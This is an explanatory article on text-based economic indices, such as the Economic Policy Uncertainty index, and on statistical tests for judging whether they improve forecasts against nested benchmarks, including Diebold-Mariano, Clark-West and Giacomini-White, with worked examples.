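# Text indices tuned for forecasting versus fixed keyword dictionaries: the evidence and the out-of-sample tests

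## Text-based indices and the benchmark they must beat

A text-based index is a time series that economists compute from documents, usually newspaper articles, so that statistical models can use the content of the news. Each value covers a day, month or quarter, and may measure how often the press writes about a subject, such as uncertainty over government policy, or how gloomy its economic coverage is. Forecasters value these indices largely for their speed, since newspapers appear daily and official figures for output or employment come out weeks after the period they describe.

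Economists build text-based indices in two broad ways. Some write a list of keywords and count the articles that contain them. Others use data to choose the words or their weights, sometimes guided by the variable they want to forecast. The second approach can adapt to the task, but it can also pick up coincidences that will not recur. Choosing between them requires a measure of forecast accuracy and a benchmark forecast that doesn't use the text.

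### From articles to a monthly series

Most indices come out of three steps: select the relevant articles, give each one a score, and average the scores by month. The best-known example is the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index, which Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built from the archives of ten leading US newspapers from 1985 onward. An article counts towards the index if it contains at least one term from each of these groups:

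- economy: "economic" or "economy"
- uncertainty: "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- policy: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

Close variants such as "regulatory" and "the Fed" also count.

An invented article might read, "Two furniture makers have postponed hiring because of uncertainty over whether Congress will renew a tax credit. Local officials fear for the town's economy." It has a term from every group, so it scores 1. If "lawmakers" replaced "Congress", a reader would learn the same thing, but the article would score 0 because the rule checks only for particular words.

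Every article scores 1 or 0, so a newspaper's monthly average is the share of its articles that pass. If 12 of a newspaper's 4,000 articles pass in a month, the share is 0.3%. Baker and colleagues divide this share by the standard deviation of the same newspaper's share over 1985 to 2009, so that a newspaper with erratic coverage does not dominate. If that standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, the newspaper's value is 3.0. They then average the values across the ten newspapers and rescale the result so that its 1985–2009 mean equals 100. If the average is 2.7 for the month and 1.8 over 1985–2009, the month's index value is 100 × 2.7 / 1.8 = 150.

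The rule can leave out episodes a casual observer would expect. The partial US government shutdowns of late 1995 and early 1996 produced more than 8,000 articles in a large newspaper archive. Fewer than a quarter mentioned the economy and fewer than 2% mentioned uncertainty, and the index shows no large spike.

Other indices use finer scores. A sentiment dictionary assigns positive and negative values to words and sums them for each article, often dividing by the article's length. Kalamara, Turrell and colleagues (2019), in a draft of *Making text count*, ran several of these rules on short test sentences. A dictionary of words related to financial stability scored "The current direction of policy is very bad" at −0.25, and at +0.25 when "good" replaced "bad", whereas the EPU rule would give both sentences 0.

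### Fixed, learned and tuned indices

A *fixed dictionary* is a word list or keyword rule chosen in advance and not fitted to the variable being forecast. A *learned index* has words, weights or features estimated from data of any kind. A *tuned index* is a learned index fitted directly to the variable being forecast. Writers often group learned and tuned indices together as "machine learning", which hides whether an index was fitted to that variable, the difference that matters most when scoring forecasts.

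The EPU rule is a fixed dictionary, but Baker and colleagues used data to help choose its policy terms. Trained students read 12,009 articles and marked those that discussed economic policy uncertainty. The researchers drew 15 common policy terms from the marked articles, formed about 32,000 combinations of four or more terms, and kept the combination whose classifications disagreed least with the students'. They did not use output, inflation or stock prices to make the choice.

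Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, used the same student labels to train language models to recognise articles about policy uncertainty. Hartley's general description of an index covers both trained models and keyword rules. A scoring model gives each article a probability between 0 and 1 of being on the subject, a threshold converts the probability into a yes or no, and an aggregation rule combines the answers. A keyword rule is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1, so the threshold has no effect. Hartley's classifier is a learned index, because its parameters come from labelled articles. It is not tuned to any economic outcome, and reproducing human labels well does not by itself mean that it forecasts an outcome such as unemployment well.

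Whether an index is tuned depends on the target as well as the method. The review *Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Kaveh-Yazdy and Zarifzadeh, 2023) describes NVIX, an index that Asaf Manela and Alan Moreira built by regressing the VIX, a measure of expected stock-market volatility derived from option prices, on the frequencies of words and two-word phrases in front-page *Wall Street Journal* articles. NVIX is tuned for forecasting the VIX but only learned when used to forecast employment. Topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, produce learned indices without any target. In *Optimal text-based time-series indices*, Ardia and Bluteau (2026) tune the keywords themselves, using an algorithm that searches for the selection matrix (a grid recording which words an article must contain) whose index best tracks or predicts a variable such as inflation.

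### The regression with and without text

To find out whether an index helps, a forecaster puts it into a regression:

y(t+h) = α + β·x(t) + γ·z(t) + ε(t+h)

The target is y, for instance the growth rate of industrial production, and x(t) is the text index in month t. The controls z(t) are other things the forecaster knows in month t, such as interest rates or the latest published value of the target. The error ε is the part of y the equation does not predict. The coefficient β measures how much the forecast changes when the index changes, holding the controls constant.

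The forecast horizon is h. With monthly data, h = 3 means a forecast three months ahead. A forecast with h = 0 is a *nowcast*, an estimate of the current period's value before the official figure is out. Publication delays matter at every horizon. In slides on the published version of *Making text count*, Turrell, Kalamara and colleagues forecast UK economic variables three, six and nine months ahead, and assume that in month t a forecaster knows the target only up to month t − 1.

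The *constrained benchmark* is the same equation with β held at zero:

y(t+h) = α + γ·z(t) + ε(t+h)

The forecaster re-estimates α and γ without the index and keeps everything else the same, including the data, controls and estimation method. Any difference in accuracy between the two equations then comes from adding the text. Statisticians call such a pair *nested* models, because the smaller is the larger with some coefficients set to zero.

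### Scoring forecasts out of sample

To test whether a text index improves forecasts, economists use *out-of-sample evaluation*, which scores forecasts only on periods that played no part in building or estimating the model. Fit to the estimation data is not enough evidence, because adding a variable to a least-squares regression never worsens that fit, even if the variable is random noise.

Clark and McCracken's (2011) survey, *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, uses R for the number of observations in the first estimation and P for the number of one-step-ahead forecasts that follow. With 240 months of data, R and P might each be 120. The first forecast then uses months 1 to 120 to predict month 121. For forecasts three months ahead, the first prediction is for month 123, which leaves only 118 forecasts. In a fixed sample, a larger P gives more evidence about accuracy but reduces R, which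 makes the coefficients less precise and the forecasts probably worse. Clark and McCracken found little guidance in the literature on where to split the sample.

As the forecast date moves forward, the forecaster can re-estimate the coefficients recursively or on a rolling window. *Recursive* estimation uses all data up to the forecast date, so a forecast made in month 150 draws on months 1 to 150. *Rolling* estimation uses only the latest R observations, here months 31 to 150. Rolling estimates adapt faster if the relation between news and the economy changes, but they are noisier because they use less data, particularly in short windows. Turrell and colleagues use windows of only 36 months. A third scheme estimates the coefficients just once, on the first R observations. With a learned or tuned index, choosing the words or weights is also part of the estimation, so the forecaster has to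 repeat it at each date with the data available then.

The usual score is the *mean squared prediction error* (MSPE), the average of the squared gaps between the actual and forecast values. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the target. Two ratios then compare the text model with its benchmark:

relative RMSE = RMSE(text) / RMSE(benchmark)

out-of-sample R² = 1 − MSPE(text) / MSPE(benchmark)

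Suppose the benchmark's RMSE is 2.0 percentage points and the text model's is 1.8. The text model's RMSE is 10% lower, for a relative RMSE of 0.90. Its MSPE is 19% lower (3.24 against 4.00), for an out-of-sample R² of 0.19. One study may therefore report a 10% improvement and another a 19% improvement for identical forecasts.

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, use this R² with the average of past returns as the benchmark, so a positive value means the regression had a lower MSPE than that average. What counts as a large value depends on the target. Once Campbell and Thompson ruled out forecasts with implausible signs, several financial ratios predicted annual US stock returns with an R² of 2% or a little more. That corresponds to an RMSE about 1% lower than the benchmark's, but they show that even a very small R² can bring investors sizeable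 gains.

### How the benchmark sets the size of the gain

The controls in z(t) determine how hard the benchmark is to beat. With no controls, the benchmark has only a constant, and its forecast is the target's past average. An autoregression adds the target's own recent values. A stronger benchmark adds many economic indicators, often condensed into a few common series called factors. Each addition leaves less for the text to explain, since much of the economic news in newspapers is already in the statistics and surveys they cover.

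Turrell and colleagues tested text measures from one set of newspapers against two benchmarks. Word counts and dictionary scores improved on an autoregression with a single lag, but added little to a benchmark that also included two factors drawn from 33 series on output, trade, employment, prices and expectations. An author who reported only the first comparison could accurately claim that dictionaries improve macroeconomic forecasts.

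A random walk can be a weaker benchmark than a constant forecast. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight*, a 2026 paper that builds 244 text-based predictors, reports RMSEs for GDP growth between 0.64 and 0.77 relative to a random walk. In its simplest form, a random walk forecasts no change from the last value. If growth were pure noise around a stable mean, this forecast would have twice the error variance of always predicting the mean, so the mean alone would score 1/√2, or about 0.71, against the random walk. Actual growth is somewhat persistent, which narrows the gap. Still, part of a gain of this size could come from growth's tendency to return to its average, and measuring how much is due to the news requires a benchmark that already includes the average.

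A comparison can also go wrong by changing two things at once. The most successful models of Turrell and colleagues use machine learning to combine text with the economic factors, while their main benchmark is an ordinary linear regression on the factors alone. The gain could come from the text, the more flexible method, or both. Holding β at zero corresponds to running the same machine-learning method without the text. Turrell and colleagues also report a comparison with a machine-learning factor model, which is closer to this test.

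Clark and McCracken point out that a larger model can have a higher MSPE than a smaller one even when the larger model is the true one, because its extra coefficients are estimated with error. A relative RMSE slightly over 1 is therefore weak evidence that the text holds no information, even against a well-chosen benchmark. Economists often add the Clark-West test, which corrects the larger model's MSPE for this estimation error.

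### Why a dictionary might win, and why a tuned index might

The first argument for a fixed dictionary is that data are scarce. Thirty years of monthly observations is only 360 points, and thirty years of quarterly GDP is 120. A dictionary index adds one coefficient to the regression, whereas Turrell and colleagues' machine-learning models start from 9,660 terms, with 36 months in each estimation window. Among thousands of words, some will have moved with inflation by chance. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* that even simple linear models overfit when the number of predictors approaches the number of observations, and that a good fit in the estimation sample then often fails to carry over to new data.

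A dictionary is also stable and easy to check. Anyone with access to the archives can repeat the EPU search, and Baker and colleagues could drop the six policy terms one at a time to confirm that no single term drives the index. But language changes, so when they extended the index back to 1900, they added "business", "industry", "commerce" and "commercial" to the economy terms and "tariff" and "war" to the policy terms. Learned indices can be transparent too. Beck, Eckert and colleagues (2026), in a Swiss National Bank working paper, present a learned sentiment indicator that outperforms both dictionary methods and surveys and still lets users identify what drives a given movement.

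The argument for tuning begins with what a dictionary leaves out. The authors of a dictionary choose words to capture a concept, such as policy uncertainty, and the concept may be only loosely related to the forecast target. Hartley's analysis of index content makes the problem precise. Articles about a looming war, about tariffs and about a routine budget debate can all pass the same rule, while each kind of coverage has its own relation to the outcome. A regression on the index then recovers roughly

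β ≈ w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + …

where βₖ is the effect of coverage of type k and wₖ depends on how much of that type the index contains and how much it varies over time. Under a keyword rule the weights are whatever the word list happens to produce. If tariff news predicts inflation and budget news does not, the budget articles only dilute the signal. Tuning can shift weight towards the tariff articles, and it can pick up useful words that nobody thought to put on a list.

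Whether tuning achieves this depends on how well the forecaster controls overfitting. Chi and colleagues find that shrinkage, which penalises large coefficients so that weak predictors count for little, is essential when there are many predictors. They use held-out data to choose how complex the model should be. Nonlinear methods added only limited accuracy to their forecasts of US unemployment. Their predictors were economic and financial series rather than text, but overfitting is a more severe problem with a list of several thousand words.

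## Testing a model against a constrained version of itself

A text model's RMSE can be lower than its constrained benchmark's by luck, because both figures are averages over a limited number of forecasts. The Diebold-Mariano test is the usual way to allow for this. It works well for forecasts from separate sources, such as a survey and a regression, but badly when one model is the other with β held at zero. In that case it often fails to detect an index that contains information. The Clark-West test corrects most of this fault, but its null hypothesis is that β is zero, and a forecaster can reject that hypothesis even when the text model forecast worse than the benchmark.

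### The Diebold-Mariano test

Call the benchmark's forecast f1 and the text model's forecast f2. Their errors are e1 = y − f1 and e2 = y − f2. For each period the forecaster computes the loss difference

d = e1² − e2²

which is positive when the text model came closer. The average of d over the P forecasts, written d̄, equals the benchmark's MSPE minus the text model's. The test that Diebold and Mariano (1995) proposed in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* is a t-test of whether this average is zero:

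DM = d̄ / √(S / P)

Here S is the variance of d. If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average and P is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution. It then exceeds 1.282 by chance about 10% of the time and 1.645 about 5% of the time. Diebold and Mariano allow almost any measure of loss besides squared error, including one that penalises forecasts more for being too low than for being too high. The errors can also be biased, non-normal and correlated over time.

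Correlation over time matters most at longer horizons. A January forecast of April's value misses the shocks of February, March and April, and a February forecast of May's value misses those of March, April and May. The two errors share two months of shocks, so 80 overlapping forecasts hold less information than 80 separate ones. For a forecast h months ahead, S therefore has to be the long-run variance

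S = g(0) + 2·[g(1) + … + g(h − 1)]

where g(j) is the covariance between d and its own value j months earlier.

These covariances are hard to estimate from a short sample. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the estimate of S is often negative at sample sizes common in applied work, so its square root can't be taken. Other estimators are always positive, but the forecaster must choose how many covariances to include and how to weight them. *ForeComp* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, tabulates eight versions of the test that differ in these choices and in their critical values. Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability*, avoid these choices by scaling the average with a measure of how much the running total of loss differences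 varies. In their simulations, this keeps the rate of false rejections closer to the intended one.

### Why the test fails for nested models

If the true β is zero and the forecaster knows every coefficient, the text model and the benchmark produce the same forecast in every period. Their errors are identical, so d is always zero, its variance S is also zero, and the test statistic is zero divided by zero.

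In practice, a forecaster has to estimate β and gets a value slightly different from zero, so the two forecasts differ a little. As the estimation sample grows, this difference shrinks, and the numerator and denominator of DM both approach zero. Clark and McCracken (2010), in the handbook chapter *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, explain that Kenneth West's 1996 general theory behind such tests requires a positive variance and so does not cover this case. The ratio still has a limiting distribution, but it is not normal.

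Its centre is also in the wrong place, as a little algebra shows. Since f2 = f1 − (f1 − f2), the text model's error is e2 = e1 + (f1 − f2). Squaring this and subtracting it from e1² gives

e1² − e2² = −2·e1·(f1 − f2) − (f1 − f2)²

If β is zero, nothing known at the forecast date, including the text index, could have predicted the benchmark's error e1. The gap f1 − f2 depends only on information known at that date, so when both sides are averaged over many forecasts, the product e1·(f1 − f2) comes to about zero. The squared gap, (f1 − f2)², is never negative, so it does not average out. Although the two models are the same when β is zero, the text model's MSPE therefore tends to exceed the benchmark's by the mean squared gap, because the text model estimates β instead of setting it to zero.

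Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, calculated how much estimation error raises a larger model's mean squared prediction error (MSPE) in the simplest case. The benchmark always forecasts zero, which is the correct forecast, and the larger model forecasts the average of the last R observations. The larger model's MSPE is then higher by a fraction 1/R, which is 10% with 10 observations, 1% with 100, and would be nearly 3% with the 36-month windows of Turrell and colleagues. The gap grows as the larger model gains coefficients. In one simulation, where the larger model had a constant and an irrelevant predictor, with 120 months for estimation and 144 forecasts, the benchmark had the lower MSPE in 90.3% of the simulated samples.

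Because the statistic is centred below zero, a forecaster who rejects the null only when DM exceeds 1.282 will almost never reject it. The test therefore gives few false alarms, but it also misses indices that improve forecasts.

### The Clark-West statistic

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, add the squared gap back. For each forecast they compute

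c = e1² − [e2² − (f1 − f2)²]

and test whether the average of c is above zero. That average is the benchmark's MSPE minus an adjusted MSPE for the text model, from which they have subtracted the mean squared gap between the forecasts. In practice the forecaster regresses c on a constant and reads off the t-statistic. A value above 1.282 rejects the hypothesis that β is zero at the 10% level, and a value above 1.645 rejects it at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because the alternative is that the text model has the lower MSPE in the population. The coefficient β itself can have either sign.

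For forecasts one period ahead, the ordinary standard error from that regression is enough. For longer horizons, the standard error needs to allow for autocorrelation, using a long-run variance like S above.

Substituting the earlier equation into the definition of c shows what the test measures:

c = 2·e1·(f2 − f1)

The difference f2 − f1 is the text's revision to the benchmark's forecast. A positive average of c means the text tended to raise the forecast when the benchmark was too low and lower it when the benchmark was too high.

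In each of two invented months, the benchmark forecasts growth of 1.5% and the text model 1.8%. In the first month actual growth is 2.0%. The errors are 0.5 and 0.2, so d is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, and adding back the squared gap between the forecasts, 0.09, gives c = 0.30. In the second month actual growth is 1.2%. The errors are −0.3 and −0.6, so d is −0.27 and c is −0.18. The average of d is −0.03, so the text model has the higher MSPE. The average of c is +0.06, which means the text's revisions are on balance in the right direction.

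### A rejection for a model that forecast worse

The same thing can happen over a full evaluation sample. Suppose that over 80 one-month-ahead forecasts the benchmark's MSPE is 1.00, the text model's is 1.02, and the mean squared gap between the forecasts is 0.06. The text model's adjusted MSPE is 1.02 − 0.06 = 0.96, so the adjusted gain is 0.04. If the standard deviation of c is 0.25, the standard error of its average is 0.25/√80, or about 0.028, and

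t = 0.04 / 0.028 ≈ 1.43

The test statistic falls between 1.282 and 1.645, the one-sided critical values at the 10% and 5% levels. The forecaster therefore rejects β = 0 at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, even though the text model's MSPE was 2% higher than the benchmark's.

The result isn't a contradiction, because the null hypothesis concerns the population value of β, the value we would estimate with unlimited data. Evidence that β differs from zero is evidence that the text contains some information about the target, but a forecaster with ten years of data may still be unable to estimate β well enough to benefit from it.

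The figures in the example also show how the information went to waste. Imagine a forecaster who had moved only a fraction λ of the way from the benchmark's forecast to the text model's. The resulting MSPE would have been

1.00 − 0.04·λ + 0.06·λ²

This is 1.02 at λ = 1, which is the text model itself, and lowest at λ = 1/3, at about 0.993. The text model moved its forecasts in the right direction, but about three times too far. Nobody knows the best λ in advance, but this is why a forecaster might shrink the coefficient on an index towards zero, as Chi and colleagues do.

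The forecast horizon also affects the test. If the 80 forecasts in the example were for three months ahead, neighbouring values of c would be correlated. If the correlations were 0.5 one month apart and 0.25 two months apart, the long-run variance would be 2.5 times the ordinary variance, and t would fall from 1.43 to about 0.9. A forecaster who used the ordinary standard error would wrongly report a significant result.

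An adjusted MSPE is a step in a test and shouldn't be reported as a measure of accuracy. The text model's actual forecasts had an MSPE of 1.02, and no one could have achieved the adjusted figure of 0.96 by using them. When β is not zero, the squared gap contains real signal as well as estimation noise, so subtracting all of it overstates how much the noise raised the MSPE.

If the hypothesis is only that β is zero, an ordinary t-test on the full sample can test it with more data than an out-of-sample test uses. Clark and McCracken's chapter reports an argument by Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian that out-of-sample tests have less power than in-sample ones and, with proper critical values, give no better protection against data mining. Clark and McCracken reply that a sequence of forecasts can reveal a relation that changes over time, which a full-sample test cannot detect. Their reply has some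 weight for text, since the vocabulary of the news changes and its link with the economy may change too.

### How good the normal approximation is

The critical values 1.282 and 1.645 come from the normal distribution, which the Clark-West statistic does not exactly follow. When R and P grow together, its limiting distribution depends on the number of extra predictors, the ratio P/R, and whether the forecaster estimates recursively or on a rolling window.

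Clark and West defend the normal critical values by checking them against tables that Todd Clark and Michael McCracken had computed. For each estimation scheme, the tables cover 400 combinations of 1 to 20 extra predictors and 20 values of P/R from 0.1 to 20. The 95th percentile was above 1.282 in every case. The 90th percentile was at or below 1.282 in all but four of the rolling cases, where it was 1.29. A forecaster with a large sample should therefore reject a true null hypothesis between 5% and 10% of the time using 1.282, and roughly 1% to 5% of the time using 1.645. Clark and West call this safe to rely on in practice but stress that they have no proof.

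The tables assume one-step forecasts and errors of constant variance. They also apply to longer horizons and changing error variance when the larger model has a single extra predictor, such as one dictionary index. A machine-learning model that starts from thousands of terms is far outside the tables' range, and the theory assumes least-squares estimation. The tests here take the index as given, which is a separate problem if the forecaster chose its words by searching the data.

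### What the simulations found

Clark and West then generated artificial data and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis. One design imitates monthly stock returns, with a slow-moving predictor resembling the dividend-price ratio, and the other imitates quarterly GDP growth, with lags of a business-cycle index as the extra predictors. They varied R, P, the estimation scheme and the behaviour of the error variance to get 48 settings, and simulated 5,000 samples for each.

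In the first set of experiments the extra predictors were useless, so every rejection was a mistake. The share of mistaken rejections is the *size* of a test, and a test at the 10% level should have a size of 0.10. Across the 48 settings, the median size was 0.080 for the Clark-West test and 0.008 for the unadjusted test, which treats the Diebold-Mariano statistic as normal. The unadjusted test got worse with more forecasts. In the stock-return design with a 120-month rolling window, its size fell from 0.018 with 120 forecasts to 0.000 with 720.

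The results from that design also match the algebra. With 720 forecasts and an error variance of 18, the average MSPE difference was −0.24, although the true difference between the models was zero. The mean squared gap between the forecasts was 0.25, and adding it back left an average of 0.01. The Clark-West test rejected too often in two of the 48 settings, but only slightly, with sizes of 0.107 and 0.111. Both settings had 120 forecasts and an error variance that depended on the predictor.

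In other experiments the predictor did help, so the share of rejections measures a test's *power*. In the stock-return design, the predictor lowers the population MSPE by about 5%. With recursive estimation, an initial sample of 120 months and 360 forecasts, the Clark-West test detected this improvement in 19.0% of samples and the unadjusted test in 3.1%. With 720 forecasts, or sixty years of monthly data, the Clark-West test detected it in only 26.0%. In the GDP design, where the predictor is much stronger, the Clark-West test detected the improvement in at least 96% of samples.

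A study that finds no significant gain from news in forecasting stock returns is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The cautious critical values explain some of the low power. With critical values from a *bootstrap*, which simulates the test on artificial data resembling the real data, the Clark-West statistic detected the stock-return predictor in 27.0% of samples. The unadjusted statistic, also with bootstrap critical values, detected it in 24.1%. It had lost most of its power when it was compared with the normal distribution.

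At long horizons the error reverses direction, and the Clark-West test rejects a true null hypothesis too often. Clark and West's appendix covers forecasts a year ahead, with standard errors that allow for the overlap between forecasts. In the stock-return design, with 120 months for estimation and 120 forecasts on a rolling window, the test rejected a true null 18.8% of the time at a nominal 10%. In the GDP design, with 80 quarters for estimation and 40 forecasts, the rate was 15.8%. It fell towards 10% with more forecasts. The bootstrap version rejected between 9.2% and 11.4% of the time across all the year-ahead settings. Clark and West acknowledge that the bootstrap had an advantage in these simulations because it used the correct form of the equations that generated the data. A Clark-West t-statistic just above 1.282 deserves suspicion in text studies that forecast six or nine months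 ahead over a short sample.

### Stock returns, GDP and exchange rates

Clark and West also applied the test to real data. In the first example, the benchmark forecasts next month's return on the S&P 500 in excess of a one-month bond's as the past average of that excess return, and the larger model adds the dividend-price ratio. The first estimation sample runs from 1954 to 1963, and the 492 forecasts run from 1964 to 2004. In the second, the benchmark forecasts next quarter's US GDP growth from its latest value, and the larger model adds four lags of the Chicago Fed's index of national activity. The first estimation uses 67 quarters, and the 80 forecasts run from 1985 to 2004. Neither example uses text, but the second has the same structure as a test of a news index against an autoregression.

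| Target and estimation scheme | Benchmark MSPE | Larger model's MSPE | Mean squared gap between forecasts | t without adjustment | Clark-West t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns, rolling | 18.92 | 19.57 | 0.67 | −2.00 | 0.04 |
| Stock returns, recursive | 18.91 | 19.14 | 0.68 | −0.63 | 1.17 |
| GDP growth, rolling | 3.89 | 3.93 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 2.07 |
| GDP growth, recursive | 3.80 | 3.67 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 2.07 |

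The rolling GDP forecasts are a real instance of the worked example. The model with the activity index had a slightly higher MSPE than the autoregression, but the Clark-West test rejects at the 5% level. The index almost certainly contains information about growth, but a forecaster using a 67-quarter rolling regression over those twenty years would have gained nothing from it. With recursive estimation, which uses more data, the index produced an MSPE about 3% lower.

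For stock returns, the evidence depends on the critical values and the estimation method. With recursive estimation, the t-statistic of 1.17 is below the conservative normal critical value of 1.282 but above the exact 10% critical value in Clark and McCracken's tables for this design, which makes it a marginal rejection. With rolling estimation, there is no sign of predictability under either set of critical values.

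Clark and West (2004) found the same pattern in monthly exchange rates. They compared a no-change forecast with a regression on the difference between two countries' interest rates, for the US dollar against four currencies. The no-change forecast had the lower MSPE for the yen, the pound and the Swiss franc. After the adjustment, the test rejected the no-change model at the 5% level for the Swiss franc as well as the Canadian dollar.

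### F-type tests and bootstrap critical values

Clark and McCracken took a different route from Clark and West. They kept the statistics in their natural form and worked out the distributions that these follow when the models are nested. Their chapter sets out four statistics. Two are t-statistics: the Diebold-Mariano ratio, which they call MSE-t, and ENC-t, which is the Clark-West t-statistic under another name. The other two resemble the F-statistic of an ordinary regression. For one-step forecasts they are

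MSE-F = P · [MSPE(benchmark) − MSPE(text)] / MSPE(text)

ENC-F = P · mean[e1·(f2 − f1)] / MSPE(text)

The F-type statistics divide by the text model's MSPE, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate the variance of the loss difference, a variance that goes to zero in nested comparisons. In the worked example, MSE-F is 80 × (−0.02)/1.02, or about −1.6, and ENC-F is 80 × 0.02/1.02, or about +1.6. "ENC" stands for encompassing. A benchmark forecast encompasses the text forecast if blending in some of the text forecast would not improve it, or in other words, if the best λ is zero.

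Printed critical values exist for one-step forecasts with errors of constant variance. In other cases the distributions depend on features of the data, and Clark and McCracken recommend a bootstrap. For a text index it would go as follows:

1. Fit the benchmark to the whole sample and keep its fitted values. Fit the text model to the whole sample and keep its residuals.
2. Make artificial residuals by multiplying the real ones by random draws from a normal distribution. For forecasts more than one period ahead, first fit a moving-average model to the residuals, so that the artificial ones overlap in the same way.
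3. Add the artificial residuals to the benchmark's fitted values. This gives an artificial history of the target in which β is zero by construction, while the text index keeps its actual values.
4. Repeat the whole forecasting exercise on the artificial history and compute the test statistic.
5. Do this many times and reject β = 0 at the 10% level if the real statistic exceeds 90% of the artificial ones.

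The procedure takes more computing than a t-test but accounts for the actual sample split and horizon. A forecaster has reason to prefer it for overlapping forecasts in short samples, where normal critical values performed worst in the simulations above.

Revisions to official data complicate all of these tests. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years, so the growth rate a forecaster used in a given month differs from the final one. Clark and McCracken report that if the revisions contain measurement noise, the standard statistics for nested models grow without limit even when β is zero. They developed an asymptotically normal variant for that case. The targets and controls in a text regression are usually revised in this way, although news archives are not.

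### Testing whether the estimated model is more accurate

Many forecasters care less about β itself than about whether to use the text model. Todd Clark distinguishes these questions in a forum thread, *Clark-McCracken test*. If the smaller model is true, the two models are equally accurate in the population, but the smaller one should forecast better in a finite sample, so it is the one to use.

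The smaller model can also be the better choice when it is false. Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, illustrate this with a target equal to a constant μ plus unpredictable noise with variance σ². One model forecasts zero and is wrong by μ. The other forecasts the average of the last R observations, which is right on average but imprecise. The expected gain in MSPE from the larger model is

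μ² − σ²/R

Estimating μ instead of setting it to zero removes a squared bias of μ² from the expected squared forecast error but adds σ²/R of estimation error. If μ² is smaller than σ²/R, the constrained model forecasts better even though it is false.

Their general result gives a rule of thumb for a text index. With rolling estimation over a window of R observations, one-step forecasts and constant error variance, adding k predictors breaks even when the variation they explain in the target, beyond what the controls explain, equals k/R of the error variance. For one index, the threshold is 1/36, or 2.8%, with a 36-month window and 1/120, or 0.8%, with a ten-year window. With recursive estimation, the threshold is lower because the sample grows. It is 0.69 times as high when the number of forecasts, P, equals the initial sample size, R. At the threshold, the index's coefficient β is about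 one standard error from zero, so a coefficient can be nonzero and still too small to be worth estimating.

Clark and McCracken built a test whose null hypothesis is this break-even point. The forecaster computes MSE-t or MSE-F as before but changes the bootstrap. Step 1 now fits the text model under a constraint that makes its extra coefficients just large enough to break even, instead of setting β to zero in the artificial histories. A rejection means the estimated text model should be expected to forecast better than the benchmark over the evaluation period. They proved the method valid for a single extra predictor at any fixed horizon, and for several predictors when the forecasts are one step ahead and the error variance is constant. In the worked example the text model's MSPE is above the benchmark's, so this test offers no support for using it, regardless of the Clark-West t-statistic.

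### The Giacomini-White test

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, use a different theory to test estimated models. They hold the estimation window at a fixed length while the number of forecasts grows, so estimation error never disappears. The two forecasts therefore differ even if β is zero, the variance of the loss difference stays positive, and an ordinary t-statistic can be used for nested models. The test compares complete forecasting methods, including the window length and the estimator as well as the equation.

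The approach has practical advantages for text forecasting. Clark and McCracken's chapter points out that it covers Bayesian and nonparametric estimators, and it doesn't require nested models. A forecaster can therefore compare a linear benchmark with a random forest that uses news, a case for which the Clark-West theory gives no guarantee. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) uses the Clark-West and Giacomini-White tests, among others, to compare machine-learning models with simple regression. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) uses the Giacomini-White test to compare nowcasts of Singapore's GDP growth with those of benchmark models.

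The theory requires a rolling window that is short relative to the number of forecasts, so it does not cover recursive estimation, under which the estimation error does fade.

A more serious objection comes from *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020), which shows that the null hypothesis, in its main form, cannot hold when the forecaster estimates the models' coefficients. The hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero at every date, given everything known at that date. This is stronger than equal accuracy on average, because it means that nothing the forecaster knows today, such as whether the economy is in recession, helps to predict which model will do better next month.

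Their argument starts by factoring the loss difference:

d = (f1 + f2 − 2y)·(f1 − f2)

Because f1 and f2 are known and different at the forecast date, the expected value of d can be zero only if the expected value of y equals their midpoint, (f1 + f2)/2. If the benchmark forecasts 2% growth and the text model 3%, expected growth must be exactly 2.5%, and it must equal the midpoint in every other month too. But the forecasts contain estimation errors. With a 60-month estimation window instead of a 36-month one, they might have been 2.1% and 2.6%, and expected growth would have to be 2.35%. Expected growth does not depend on the forecaster's choice of window, so it cannot equal both midpoints.

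Zhu and Timmermann prove this for nested and non-nested models, and for rolling and expanding windows. Even when no coefficients are estimated, the hypothesis fails if the target's expected value depends on data older than the window, as it does in many standard time-series models.

A forecaster could instead test the weaker hypothesis that the two methods are equally accurate on average, which can hold with a rolling window. The original one-step statistic is unreliable for this test because its standard error assumes that the loss differences are uncorrelated over time. Rolling estimates from neighbouring months share most of their data, which makes the loss differences correlated. Zhu and Timmermann simulated this with a break-even design like the one above, a 30-month window, 200 forecasts and a nominal size of 5%. The original test rejected 3.8% of the time with mildly skewed shocks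 and 29.8% of the time with strongly skewed shocks. In the strongly skewed case, a Diebold-Mariano test with autocorrelation-robust standard errors did little better, at 28.3%. Economic data with occasional deep recessions are also skewed, although perhaps less than in the strongly skewed simulation.

With an expanding window, the statistic doesn't follow a normal distribution even in very large samples. If the first estimation uses half the data, a two-sided test at the nominal 5% level rejects the null hypothesis 15.8% of the time. McCracken's *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (2020) gives a counterexample in which a test statistic that Giacomini and White had described as asymptotically normal grows without limit even though the null hypothesis is true.

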